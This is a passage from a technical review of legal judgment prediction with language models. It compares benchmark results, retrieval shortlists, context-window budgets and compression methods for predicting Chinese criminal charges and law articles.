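To separate the effects, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time, for example by giving Qwen a shortlist of ten charge names, or the full list of charges with their definitions. Shui and colleagues came closer to this by testing the same charges with and without a shortlist. However, their prompt without a shortlist listed no charges, so the gains they found don't show whether ten names work better than 119.

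Another missing piece is the retriever's recall at 10, the share of cases in which BM25 put the right article among the ten. Xu and colleagues do not report it. If a model always picks from the shortlist, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\text{recall at 10}\times\text{accuracy when the right article is listed}$$

GPT-4's accuracy was 61.8%, so recall at 10 must have been at least about that high. Beyond this, the score fits very different situations:

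| If recall at 10 was | GPT-4's accuracy when the right article was listed | Errors due to BM25 | Errors due to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 30% of cases | 8% of cases |
| 80% | 77% | 20% of cases | 18% of cases |
| 90% | 69% | 10% of cases | 28% of cases |

In the first situation, GPT-4 is good at reading articles, and a better search would fix most of the errors. In the last situation, GPT-4 would be wrong in nearly a third of cases even with a perfect search. Xu and colleagues guess that a more accurate retriever would help. It likely would, but their results don't show how much.

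### Asking for the answer directly

*LawBench* tested 51 models on 500 cases from CAIL2018 for each task, without using a list of charges or a shortlist of articles.

For charges, the prompt tells the model to act as a judge and name the charge. In the sample case, a man named Ren made up two traffic accidents and got an insurer to pay him about 24,400 yuan, and the correct answer is insurance fraud. According to the paper's task description, the model also receives the number of the applicable article, but the sample prompt contains only the facts. If the models did receive the number, the task was easier than the sample prompt suggests, at least for a model that remembers the criminal code.

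For articles, the prompt contains the facts and the charge, and the model must give only article numbers. In the sample case, Zhang owed almost 15,000 yuan on a credit card and did not pay after the bank had tried twice to collect. The answer is Article 196. Given the charge, the model mainly needs to recall which article defines that crime. Xu and colleagues' article task requires a different skill, because the model must choose which of ten article texts fits the facts.

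The score for both tasks is F1, because some cases have several charges or articles. These are the original zero-shot scores of six leading models from 2023:

| | Charges (F1) | Articles, with the charge given (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.0 | 52.5 |
| ChatGPT | 35.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-Chat | 40.7 | 44.6 |
| InternLM-Chat | 41.1 | 34.9 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 55.9 | 25.2 |
| ChatLaw-13B | 27.9 | 33.3 |

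GPT-4 did better on articles than on charges, which may be partly because the prompt for articles included the charge. ChatGPT did worse on articles than on charges even with the charge in the prompt, so it probably had not memorized the article numbers well.

The scoring method may have lowered the charge scores. A program searched each answer for the exact names of known charges, so it gave no credit for a correct charge described in other words. A simple search could also find "fraud" inside "insurance fraud" and count it as a second, wrong charge. The paper does not state whether the program prevented this.

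Fuzi-Mingcha and ChatLaw are models trained for law. Fuzi-Mingcha had the highest charge score of the six models, 14 points above GPT-4's, but its article score was less than half of GPT-4's. Fuzi-Mingcha averaged 33.1 over all 20 LawBench tasks, while GPT-4 averaged 52.4. This average also covers tasks such as proofreading and summarising news reports, so it would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for predicting charges.

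### Newer models with a few options

*LegalOne* reports separate charge and article scores for newer models, on LexEval rather than LawBench. Each task has 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on CAIL2018 cases, which the model answers without explaining its reasoning. *LexEval* draws the wrong options at random from other charges or articles, and the article options are numbers without any text.

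| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Charges | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.1 | 96.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.3 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 80.6 | 96.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 80.6 | 97.4 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 81.3 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.8 | 83.3 |

The article scores are impressive given that the options showed only article numbers, but the wrong options were chosen at random, which makes the questions easy. In the printed example, the defendant sold 0.7 grams of methamphetamine for 300 yuan, and the options are Articles 418, 347, 490 and 252. Article 347 covers drug trafficking, Article 418 covers corrupt recruitment of officials and students, Article 252 covers interfering with other people's letters, and the Criminal Law has no Article 490. A model can answer correctly by associating drug crimes with roughly the right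 range of article numbers. It does not have to distinguish trafficking from possession, which is in Article 348. The wrong options in BM25 shortlists are probably harder to rule out, since the search favours articles that share words with the case.

The answer printed with this example is Article 490, which appears to be a mistake. Such mistakes are probably rare, because models could not reach 97% if many questions had them.

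Oddly, GPT-5 has the lowest charge score in the table, and Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, is only about 3 points below Qwen3-Max. The questions may be holding the scores down. In the printed example, a man tried to steal an electric tricycle, and the options include both "theft" and "property infringement". Theft belongs to the code's chapter on property crimes, and LexEval allows several answers to a question, so a model could reasonably choose both. That answer would be marked wrong. If many questions have overlapping options like these, they could explain some of GPT-5's errors, but *LegalOne* does not analyse those errors.

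GPT-5 averaged 71.8 on LexEval, well above GPT-4o's 62.3, even though GPT-4o did better on both charges and articles. As with LawBench, the average covers many other abilities (23 tasks in all, including translation and ethics).

The LegalOne models provide some of the best evidence that choosing a charge requires different knowledge from choosing a law article. They are small Qwen3 base models trained further on Chinese legal material. The table compares their results with those of the standard Qwen3 models of the same size.

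| Accuracy (%) | Matching a number to its text | Articles | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1 | 83.3 | 77.8 |
| LegalOne-1.7B | 96.0 | 94.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8 | 91.0 | 80.7 |
| LegalOne-8B | 99.7 | 98.0 | 80.1 |

After legal training, the smaller model recalled nearly all of the article numbers, up from about half. Its article score rose by 11 points, but its charge score rose by only 1.4. The larger model also improved on articles but not on charges. These results are consistent with the models already being able to interpret the charge names and mainly lacking the article numbers, although flawed charge questions could also have hidden an improvement.

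### Writing the numbers without options

Article numbers are much harder to get right when the model has to produce all of them itself. *ChJGBench* has models write the reasoning and ruling of a judgment, then compares the charges and legal provisions with those in the real judgment. On 1,022 criminal cases, seven general-purpose models had F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.98 for charges but only 0.50 to 0.75 for provisions. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest provision score, 0.746, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.642.

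These are few-shot scores, and the difference between the tasks is partly due to the set-up. The models receive the background section of the judgment, which in a Chinese criminal case usually includes the prosecutor's accusation, so they may often be able to copy the charge. The list of provisions to predict is also longer than in CAIL2018, because courts cite articles on matters such as voluntary surrender and suspended sentences as well as the one that defines the crime. A model loses marks for each article it leaves out or wrongly adds.

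## Does input length force retrieval?

Input length was the reason that Xu and colleagues gave for leaving out solved cases and for shortlisting law articles. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. To choose among the labels, a model has to read the text of each one, or a solved case that illustrates it.
2. All this material together is longer than the context window.
3. Nothing shorter would do.
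4. The developer therefore has to pick a shortlist before prompting the model.

The argument also assumes that all the labels have to be in a single prompt. A developer could instead ask the model about each label separately.

### What the model already knows

Charge names are often informative on their own, and the LegalOne tests suggest that some newer models also know the article numbers. These models need the article texts less, at least for a well-known code. The first premise doesn't account for this, because it treats the prompt as the model's only source of law.

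Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, put the text of the section in the prompt instead of relying on this kind of knowledge. They worked with Indian criminal cases and could not tell whether a model had learned what, for example, Section 498A of the Indian Penal Code covers (cruelty to a woman by her husband or his relatives). Checking this for all 100 sections in their dataset would have been difficult. Including the text is sensible when the model may not know the code well. It is essential when the legislature has changed an article since the model's training, so the first premise holds for such articles.

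### A token budget

Shui and colleagues found that their test descriptions had a median length of 396.5 tokens with the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 share. At that length, one solved case for each of the 119 charges in CAIL-small would take about 47,200 tokens. Other tokenizers split Chinese text differently, which would change the total.

| Tokenizer | Median description (tokens) | One for each of 119 charges |
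|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM | 206.5 | 24,600 |
| BLOOMZ | 210.5 | 25,000 |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 396.5 | 47,200 |
| Vicuna | 496.0 | 59,000 |

A few descriptions are very long, so randomly chosen cases would probably need more room than this, but a researcher can choose short cases.

The length of the 103 article texts is harder to estimate. Article 264, on theft, has about 140 characters in Chinese, but some, such as Article 347 on drug trafficking, are much longer. If the average article is as long as Article 264 and each character takes one token, the 103 articles total about 14,000 tokens. If the average is twice as long and each character takes two tokens, they total about 58,000. The true figure is probably between the two.

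The next table compares these totals with the context windows of several models. OpenAI's November 2023 announcement of GPT-4 Turbo also lists the windows of the company's older models, and Microsoft's *gpt-4-32k* page gives the exact sizes for GPT-4. The last row comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open models.

| Model | Window (tokens) | 119 solved cases | 103 article texts |
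|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, standard version | 8,192 | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | about 16,000 | No | Only at the lowest estimate |
| GPT-4, long version | 32,768 | No | Perhaps |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 128,000 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1,000,000 | Yes | Yes |

The second premise was therefore true of the standard GPT-4 in early 2023, but not of the GPT-4 that Xu and colleagues tested a year later, which their footnotes identify as the preview of GPT-4 Turbo. A single prompt to that model could have included a solved case for every charge and the text of every article, which total about 105,000 tokens even by the high estimate.

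Two of their open models, Llama-2-7b-128k and Yi-6B-200k, also have large windows, as the names indicate. Llama-2 has the same tokenizer as Vicuna, so 119 solved cases would take up less than half of its window. A third open model, chatglm3-6b-32k, might have had just enough room for them if its tokenizer uses as few tokens as the first ChatGLM's.

GPT-3.5 was the clear exception, with a context window of about 16,000 tokens. A prompt given to all six models has to fit the smallest window. That would be a reasonable defence of the shortlist, but Xu and colleagues instead refer to an input length limit for language models in general.

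A list of charge names takes up much less of the input. Even at 20 tokens a name, 119 names take about 2,400 tokens. Shui and colleagues could have fit their 112 charge names and a 1,000-token description into the 4,000-token version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Truncation, memory, cost and accuracy

Researchers have other reasons to keep prompts short, and it is easy to mistake these for the limit of the window.

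Shui and colleagues set their own input limit, cutting test descriptions to 1,000 tokens although GPT-4 could take in eight times as many. They counted tokens with each model's own tokenizer, so the limit shortened 73 of the 560 descriptions for Vicuna, 43 for ChatGPT and GPT-4, 8 for ChatGLM and 6 for BLOOMZ. They set a tighter limit of 500 tokens for solved cases. About 31% of the test descriptions were longer than 500 tokens when counted with ChatGPT's tokenizer.

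Truncating CAIL2018 case descriptions probably reduces accuracy very little. Xu and colleagues trained one version of their classifier on 512 tokens per case and another on 1,024. The second version also used a network pre-trained on long legal documents, which should have helped it, but accuracy rose only from 89.9% to 90.2% on charges and from 85.9% to 86.1% on law articles.

Graphics memory is a separate limit. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in what engineers call the KV cache. Llama-2-7B stores two sets of 4,096 numbers in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes a number, that is about half a megabyte per token:

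$$2\times 4{,}096\times 32\times 2\text{ bytes}\approx 0.52\text{ MB}$$

The 59,000 tokens of solved cases would therefore need about 31 gigabytes, plus roughly 13 for the model itself. Pawar and colleagues had 20 gigabytes, and longer prompts often used up all of that memory. A developer can run out of memory long before reaching the context window given in the model's name. Newer designs need less memory. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the larger model in the family needs only 10% as much cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, for a prompt of a million tokens.

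Developers who pay another company to run the model don't have to manage its memory, but they pay for every token. In November 2023, OpenAI charged one cent per 1,000 input tokens for GPT-4 Turbo. At the high estimate, a prompt with all 103 articles would have cost about 58 cents, and one with ten articles about 6 cents. Running all 26,749 test cases in CAIL-small would have cost about $15,500 with the full list and $1,600 with ten articles. Cost is a good reason to use a shortlist on a large test set, but it did not rule out testing the full list, since a random sample of 1,000 cases would have cost about $580.

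Putting the full list of articles first in the prompt may also save computation, because every case then begins with the same text, which the system can process once and reuse. *DeepSeek-V4* describes storing the cached results on disk for this purpose. A shortlist changes from case to case, so the system can reuse much less.

A prompt can fit in the context window and still be too long for the model to use well. *DeepSeek-V4* includes two tests at a million tokens. MRCR measures how well a model finds information in its prompt, and CorpusQA is closer to real use.

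| Score at one million tokens | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |

DeepSeek-V4's scores on MRCR are stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly lower beyond that. Everything in the token budget above fits within the stable range. The scores also depend heavily on whether the model reasons before it answers, and Xu and colleagues told their models to output only the answer.

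These results may not hold for criminal cases, because finding a passage is easier than comparing 103 articles, some of which differ by a few words. The results also come from a newer model than GPT-4 Turbo, which may have been worse at using a long prompt. The possible loss of accuracy is still a better argument for a shortlist than the size of the context window, but it needs to be tested on the task itself.

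### Many labels or long cases

The length of a full prompt is roughly

$$F+N\times a$$

where $F$ is the length of the fact description, $N$ is the number of labels and $a$ is the average length of the text or solved case for each label. In CAIL-small, $F$ is about 400 tokens and $N\times a$ is in the tens of thousands. The facts are only a few percent of the total at most, so shortening them would hardly help.

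Pawar and colleagues used ILSI, a dataset of more than 66,000 cases from India's Supreme Court and High Courts, labelled with the 100 most frequently used sections of the Indian Penal Code. The sections average 44.8 words, so all 100 come to about 4,500 words. The case descriptions in the test set average 57 sentences, or about 1,700 words assuming 30 words per sentence. The standard deviation is 140 sentences, so a case one standard deviation above the average would have about 5,900 words, more than all the sections together.

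Chinese descriptions are short partly because CAIL2018 leaves out cases with several defendants. In *ZipLJP*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Lou, Wang and colleagues give an average length of 441 for CAIL2018 and 3,041 for MultiLJP, a Chinese dataset that includes such cases. The longest description in MultiLJP has 98,688 characters. A system for real courts would have to handle both many labels and some very long cases.

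### One prompt per statute

Pawar and colleagues dealt with long cases and many labels in three steps. A summarising program first reduced each case to its 25 most important sentences. A trained classifier, which they call AoS, then picked the five sections most likely to apply. Finally, they gave the language model the summary and the text of one section at a time, and asked it to say whether the section applied and explain why in at most two sentences. In a second version of the prompt, the model first listed what the case and the section had in common. The researchers also masked every number in the case descriptions, because some were section numbers that gave away the answer.

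The test ran GPT-4o mini and Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 cases. Cases in this dataset have about four correct sections on average. Precision and recall in the table are calculated over all labels pooled together, as in micro-F1.

| | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoS alone | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 33.1 |
| AoS, then GPT-4o mini | 44.8 | 36.6 | 40.3 | 26.3 |
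| AoS, then GPT-4o mini with common points | 44.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 26.9 |
| AoS, then Mistral | 43.6 | 25.3 | 32.1 | 19.5 |
| AoS, then Mistral with common points | 42.7 | 30.9 | 35.8 | 23.7 |

The classifier did better without the second check. Adding the check lowered precision slightly, as well as recall, even though a check meant to reject wrong sections should at least raise precision. This resembles the retrieval paradox in the 2023 study. Pawar and colleagues point out that the language models had no training cases and that the team had the resources only for small models, so a stronger model might do better.

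On European human rights cases, with only ten possible articles, the classifier again beat GPT-4o mini, with a micro-F1 of 77.4 against 61.7. The ten articles average 138 words each, so a prompt containing all of them would have been under 1,400 words plus the case. The researchers still used a shortlist of three and asked about one article at a time.

Asking about each label separately avoids the context window limit but increases the total amount of text, because the model has to read the facts again each time. The total is $N\times(F+a)$ instead of $F+N\times a$. For the Indian cases, a summary of 25 sentences with 30 words each has 750 words. Using a separate prompt for each of the 100 sections would then take about 79,500 words per case, compared with about 5,200 for a single prompt containing the summary and all 100 sections.

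Pawar and colleagues used the classifier because they considered 100 prompts per case infeasible. But their five prompts still add up to about 4,000 words, not much less than the single prompt. At about four tokens for every three words, the single prompt would have about 7,000 tokens and would have fitted even in the standard GPT-4's 8,192-token window. So the code was not too long for a single prompt in general, though their hardware may not have had enough memory to run it with Mistral.

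Separate prompts may also produce too many yes answers, as they did with ChatGPT in the 2023 study. This matters less for Indian cases, which often have several correct sections, than for CAIL-small cases, which have exactly one.

Pawar and colleagues note that putting the text in the prompt lets the model handle a new or amended section without retraining. Their full system would lose part of this advantage because its classifier chooses from a fixed set of sections. It would never shortlist a new section, so the language model would not receive it.

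### Compressing the facts

Lou and colleagues shorten the case instead of the list of labels. Their method, ZipLJP, splits the facts into sentences and uses an embedding model to turn each sentence, and each legal provision that defines a charge, into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The method keeps only the 20% of sentences whose numbers are closest to those of the provisions.

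They trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on the shortened facts from MultiLJP, and compared ZipLJP with other ways of reducing the text.

| Input | Charges: accuracy (%) | Articles: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no compression | 85.4 | 87.7 |
| LLMLingua-2, a prompt compressor | 87.3 | 83.1 |
| ExSum, which extracts sentences | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| Summary written by Qwen-Plus | 90.6 | 92.2 |
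| ZipLJP | 91.7 | 93.6 |

Summarizing cases with a large model worked almost as well as ZipLJP, but it requires an extra call to that model for each case. ZipLJP needs only a small embedding model with 110 million parameters.

Shortening the input does not seem to have made the predictions better, although the table could suggest that long inputs confuse the model. In another experiment, Lou and colleagues varied the share of sentences they kept from 5% to 100%. Accuracy was lower when they kept less than 20%, but above 20% it stayed at a similar level, even with the full text. Compression therefore saved memory and time without much loss of accuracy. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning may have come from something else, such as the fixed sentence with blanks for the article, charge and prison term that they trained the model to complete.

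They also gave a model more and more of the text. Accuracy generally rose up to about 6,000 tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly. A cap of 500 or 1,000 tokens, which does little harm in CAIL2018, could therefore lower accuracy more in longer cases.

Two models that Lou and colleagues did not train were also slightly more accurate with the compressed facts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's accuracy rose from 90.8% to 92.7% on charges and from 89.1% to 91.1% on articles, and GPT-4's rose from 89.7% to 93.1% on charges and from 87.3% to 90.6% on articles. But macro-F1 rose in two of the four comparisons and fell in the other two, so the gains may be mostly on common labels. The paper does not specify which dataset these results come from.

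A method that keeps the sentences most similar to the law could also drop an important fact that isn't worded in legal terms. In Gong's bribery case, a sentence about who owned the company could be decisive, but the method might drop it because it doesn't resemble any law article closely enough.

### Shorter labels and smaller groups

The third premise, that no shorter text would be enough, looks weak for the labels too. Xu and colleagues themselves suggest summarising the legal material so that more of it fits. About 35 of the roughly 140 characters in Article 264 define the crime, and the rest set out the penalties. A model that has to name the article but not the punishment probably doesn't need most of the penalty text. If other articles have similar proportions, the 103 definitions would take between 4,000 and 15,000 tokens, which might have fitted even in GPT-3.5's context window.

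Compression could also shorten the solved cases. If a method like ZipLJP kept 20% of each one, 119 cases would take about 9,400 tokens instead of 47,200. Lou and colleagues compressed only the case to be decided, so it is unclear how well a compressed case would work as an example.

The model could instead choose a chapter of the code first and then read only that chapter's articles. This works well for crimes whose close alternatives are in the same chapter, as robbery and theft are. It works badly for taking bribes, because Article 385 is in the chapter on embezzlement and bribery, while Article 163 is in the chapter on economic crimes. The model would have to decide whether Gong counted as an official before reading either article, and it could not correct a mistake later. Chapters also vary greatly in size, from about 15 articles for property crimes to more than 90 for economic crimes,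 although not all of these are in CAIL-small.

Grouping articles by similar wording, as D-LADAN does, would avoid the problem with bribery, since Articles 163 and 385 would end up together.

### The whole code in one prompt

The simplest alternative is to give the model every article. According to Pawar and colleagues, earlier work by Vats and colleagues included a list of statutes with their texts in the prompts and reported excellent zero-shot predictions. But neither Xu and colleagues nor Pawar and colleagues compared a full list with a shortlist, so their results don't show whether retrieval helped or hurt.

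A fair comparison would give the same model the same cases, once with all 103 articles and once with the ten that BM25 ranks highest. It would also vary the order of the articles, in case the model favours those near the beginning or end. A model that picks from the shortlist cannot score above BM25's recall at 10. Using the full list removes that limit but adds 93 articles that the model could confuse with the right one. The baseline for GPT-4 is 61.8%.

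## How retrieval-augmented prompting works and how much it helps

Retrieval-augmented prompting adds search results to the prompt before the model answers. The results can be charge names, law articles, past cases or a mixture. Newer models can take a whole legal code as input, so the main reason to use retrieval now is to improve accuracy rather than to shorten the prompt. Retrieving a shortlist of possible answers can raise accuracy by excluding wrong ones, but it sometimes excludes the right one too.

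### The ceiling

Suppose a shortlist has $k$ labels. Let $r$ be its recall at $k$, and let $c$ be the model's accuracy when the correct label is listed. When the correct label is missing, the model can still be right by giving an answer that isn't on the list, and $o$ is the share of those cases in which it does so. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=r\times c+(1-r)\times o$$

If the model has to choose from the list, $o$ is zero and accuracy is $r\times c$. Suppose a search puts the right article on the list in 80 cases out of 100, and the model picks it in 75% of those 80, so it gets 60 cases right. Of the 40 errors, 20 come from the search and 20 from the model. Even a perfect model could not get more than 80 cases right with these lists.

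A longer list raises $r$ but tends to lower $c$, because the model has more wrong options to reject. If a longer list had a recall of 90%, the model would have to choose correctly at least 67% of the time when the right label is on the list to keep its overall accuracy at 60%. A developer also needs to know the model's accuracy without a shortlist. If it gets 65% right when it sees every label, using this shortlist lowers its accuracy by five percentage points.

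Some systems search in two stages. *LegalMALR* (2026), a system for finding Chinese statutes, first collects a broad pool of candidates, then has a language model rank them by how well they apply. The second stage can move the right article up the list but cannot recover one that the first stage missed. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) retrieves ten law articles and ten charge definitions for each case. To find past cases, it adds a BM25 keyword score to an embedding similarity score, so a case can rank highly even if it describes the same conduct in different words.

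### Searching definitions

In *Athena*, Peng and Chen (2024) gave a language model the names of the 68 charges in their version of CAIL2018 and had it write a definition and an invented example case for each. For a new case, their system compares the facts with the invented examples and puts the $k$ closest charges in the prompt, with their definitions and examples. They measured both recall and accuracy at several values of $k$.

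With five charges on the list, the invented examples raised recall by about ten percentage points, probably because a fact description has little in common with a bare charge name. A search using only the names needed a list nearly twice as long to reach similar recall.

| Charges on the list | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (%) | 0 | 70 | 84 | 91 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
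| GPT-4o, accuracy (%) | 81 | 76 | 89 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy (%) | 49 | 70 | 75 | 84 | 82 | 86 | 81 | 80 |

With one charge on the list, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76%, above the list's recall of 70%. The model could choose a charge that wasn't on the list, and it must have done so correctly in at least 6% of all cases. Its accuracy was still lower than with no list, so the single suggestion hurt more often than it helped. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was less accurate without a list, gained 21 points from the same suggestion.

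The right-hand side of the table can help a developer judge whether a shortlist is needed at all. GPT-4o did about as well with a list of 64 charges, almost the full set of 68, as it did with 8, 16 or 32. The upper limit on $c$, which is accuracy divided by recall, fell from 98% with eight charges to 94% with 64, but recall rose by about the same amount, so accuracy barely changed. The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did benefit from a shorter list, with accuracy of 86% for 16 charges and 80% for 64.

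The test had only 256 cases, so a difference of one or two points means little. The full list was also still sorted by similarity, so the search may have helped even when it excluded almost nothing. The cases followed the natural mix of charges, which makes 95% easier to reach. When Peng and Chen weighted all charges equally in a larger, rebalanced sample, accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points lower than when they weighted charges by frequency. The hard cases included distinguishing arson from negligently causing a fire, and classifying thefts that also sabotaged electrical equipment.

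### A classifier proposes and the language model decides

*Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* describes a system called PLJP, which relies much more on solved cases. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises the facts under three headings: the defendant's state of mind, the conduct, and later circumstances such as surrender to the police.
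2. A trained classifier proposes three labels.
3. For each label, a search finds the most similar past case with that label, in a database of 4,000 solved cases.
4. The language model compares the new case with the three past cases and picks a label.

The system predicts the article first and includes it in the prompt for the charge.

In one case, the defendant rented other people's cars and sold them. BERT predicted contract fraud, apparently because the word "contract" appears in the facts. Given a past case for each candidate charge, the language model correctly predicted ordinary fraud. The contract was only a means to the crime, and the deception did not take place in making it.

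The researchers tested PLJP with text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete language model, on CAIL2018 cases and on 1,698 newer cases chosen so that the model could not have seen them in training.

| Accuracy (%) | Charges, CAIL2018 | Charges, newer cases | Articles, CAIL2018 | Articles, newer cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 25.9 | 44.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| BERT alone | 89.1 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
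| PLJP without past cases | 85.0 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 54.7 |
| PLJP without the three labels | 72.8 | 42.3 | 67.4 | 45.3 |
| PLJP | 95.0 | 94.2 | 87.1 | 94.2 |

When predicting charges on CAIL2018, the language model did worse with only BERT's three candidate labels than BERT did alone, a result similar to the retrieval paradox of 2023. Adding a past case for each label raised accuracy by ten points and put the combined system ahead of BERT. If the model always picked one of the three labels, BERT's recall at 3 must have been at least 95%, which is easier to reach because the test had only 42 charges.

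PLJP could raise overall accuracy while doing worse on some charges. When a simpler classifier, a convolutional network, proposed the labels, PLJP raised charge accuracy on CAIL2018 from 87.5% to 91.5%, but macro-F1 fell from 88.2 to 80.1.

### Candidates from the model's own memory

*Enabling Discriminative Reasoning in LLMs for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method without retrieval, ADAPT, named after its three steps: ask, discriminate and predict. The model first answers questions about who the defendant is, what the defendant did, what resulted, whose interests were harmed, and whether the act was intentional. It then lists the most likely charges from memory and checks each against those answers. Finally, it predicts the charges and law articles.

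For Gong, the company manager who took a bribe, asking about the defendant's position would reveal the fact that determines whether Article 163 or Article 385 applies. A model that answers directly could miss that fact.

ADAPT helped only a little as a prompt. The test had 1,120 CAIL2018 cases and 191 charges, and an answer counted as correct only if every charge matched. Qwen2-72B scored 56.2% with a zero-shot prompt, 57.4% with ordinary solved examples, and 58.4% with ADAPT, which also uses solved examples. On law articles, it scored 59.7% with ADAPT, lower than the 62.9% it scored with ordinary step-by-step examples.

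Training helped much more. Deng and colleagues gave the 72B model the correct answers and had it write out the reasoning for each step, then trained Qwen2-7B on the results. Qwen2-7B then reached 77.9% on charges and 78.3% on articles. Training it on the answers alone gave 74.1% and 74.0%, so most of the improvement over prompting came from labelled data.

When the candidates came from BERT instead of the model, accuracy fell to 70.2% on charges and 69.5% on articles, because BERT's list often lacked the right label and the model could only pick something close to it. This recall ceiling may not explain the whole drop. The right label was always on the list during training, so the model was never trained to choose a label outside it. The combination still beat BERT alone, which scored 64.6% on charges.

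### Adding the charges that a model overlooks

A model that lists its own candidates can also miss the right charge. *GLARE* tries to prevent this by expanding the model's list. For each charge on the list, the system adds the three most similar charges from the same chapter of the code, the three most similar from other chapters, and the three that most often appear with it in past cases. Including other chapters matters for pairs such as Articles 163 and 385, which both cover taking bribes but are in different chapters.

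The system then retrieves five past cases, each with an explanation of why the charge applied and the alternatives did not. A language model wrote these explanations in advance, after being given the correct charge. In one case, a man named Song bought two forged invoices to document his company's rent payments. The explanation supports a charge of issuing false invoices and rules out possessing forged invoices, because possession was only the means and has a lower maximum penalty. The model can also search the web for the difference between two charges.

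The researchers tested these additions with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on 1,000 CAIL2018 cases spread evenly over the charges.

| | Charges, accuracy (%) | Articles, accuracy (%) | Rare or confusing charges, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 82.5 | 84.0 | 78.4 |
| Five past cases with their labels | 89.4 | 90.4 | 84.6 |
| GLARE | 89.7 | 91.3 | 90.7 |

Five ordinary past cases gave nearly all of the improvement on the full test. The expanded list and the explanations made much difference only on rare and confusing charges, where GLARE scored six points higher than simple retrieval. When the researchers removed only the past cases from GLARE, charge accuracy fell to 80.0%, lower than with no retrieval. More candidate charges and a web search evidently did not help QwQ without solved cases to compare.

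Retrieving past cases also narrowed the gap between the models. Without retrieval, QwQ-32B was eight points ahead of Qwen2.5-32B on charges, but with five past cases it was less than one point ahead. *GLARE* suggests that models given only the facts and labels of past cases match similar facts and copy the labels. That would explain why the stronger model's reasoning gave it less of an advantage.

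### Which designs are still zero-shot

| | Where the candidates come from | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Athena | A search of invented examples | A list of charge names |
| ADAPT, prompted | The model's memory | A few solved examples |
| ADAPT, trained | The model's memory | About 118,000 labelled cases |
| PLJP | A trained classifier | Labelled cases for training, 4,000 of which it also searches |
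| GLARE | The model's memory, then similar and co-occurring charges | A large collection of labelled cases to search |

Only Athena could work for a criminal code with no published judgments, because the example cases in its prompts are invented. Its prompts are still not strictly zero-shot, since the examples include charges. The other designs all use decided cases, so their scores should be compared with those of a classifier trained on the same cases.

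### The November 2026 comparison

In November 2026, Yang, Tan and colleagues made such a comparison in *LegalEvolver*. They tested 18 methods on 1,000 CAIL2018 cases with one defendant each, and on 2,000 cases from CMDL, a Chinese dataset with 2 to 28 defendants per case. The CMDL descriptions are almost three times as long on average. Both test sets are balanced, and together they cover 201 charges.

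All the retrieval methods in the table run on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They are *agentic*, meaning the model decides during its reasoning when to search and what to search for. Each method can make up to ten searches per case in four collections: 491 articles of the criminal law, past cases, 7,214 clauses of judicial interpretations (official guidance on applying the law), and 64 sections of sentencing guidelines. Each search returns at most four short passages.

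Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by macro-F1.

| | Charges, one defendant | Articles, one defendant | Charges, several defendants | Articles, several defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained classifiers* | | | | |
| TopJudge | 71.8 / 63.6 | 75.7 / 64.6 | 79.5 / 80.2 | 80.4 / 82.6 |
| NeurJudge | 71.2 / 63.0 | 74.8 / 62.0 | 74.0 / 74.7 | 77.1 / 79.0 |
| BERT | 76.4 / 68.7 | 80.6 / 68.3 | 79.3 / 80.1 | 81.6 / 83.3 |
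| LawFormer | 73.3 / 64.3 | 78.7 / 65.9 | 75.9 / 76.6 | 79.9 / 81.8 |
| *Direct prompting* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 / 34.6 | 60.9 / 42.8 | 73.6 / 78.3 | 67.5 / 77.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 50.6 / 30.0 | 46.2 / 28.5 | 62.6 / 65.1 | 66.9 / 70.8 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 67.1 / 42.9 | 71.8 / 52.4 | 72.5 / 73.5 | 81.1 / 84.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.6 / 42.3 | 71.3 / 54.7 | 69.4 / 73.0 | 73.3 / 82.7 |
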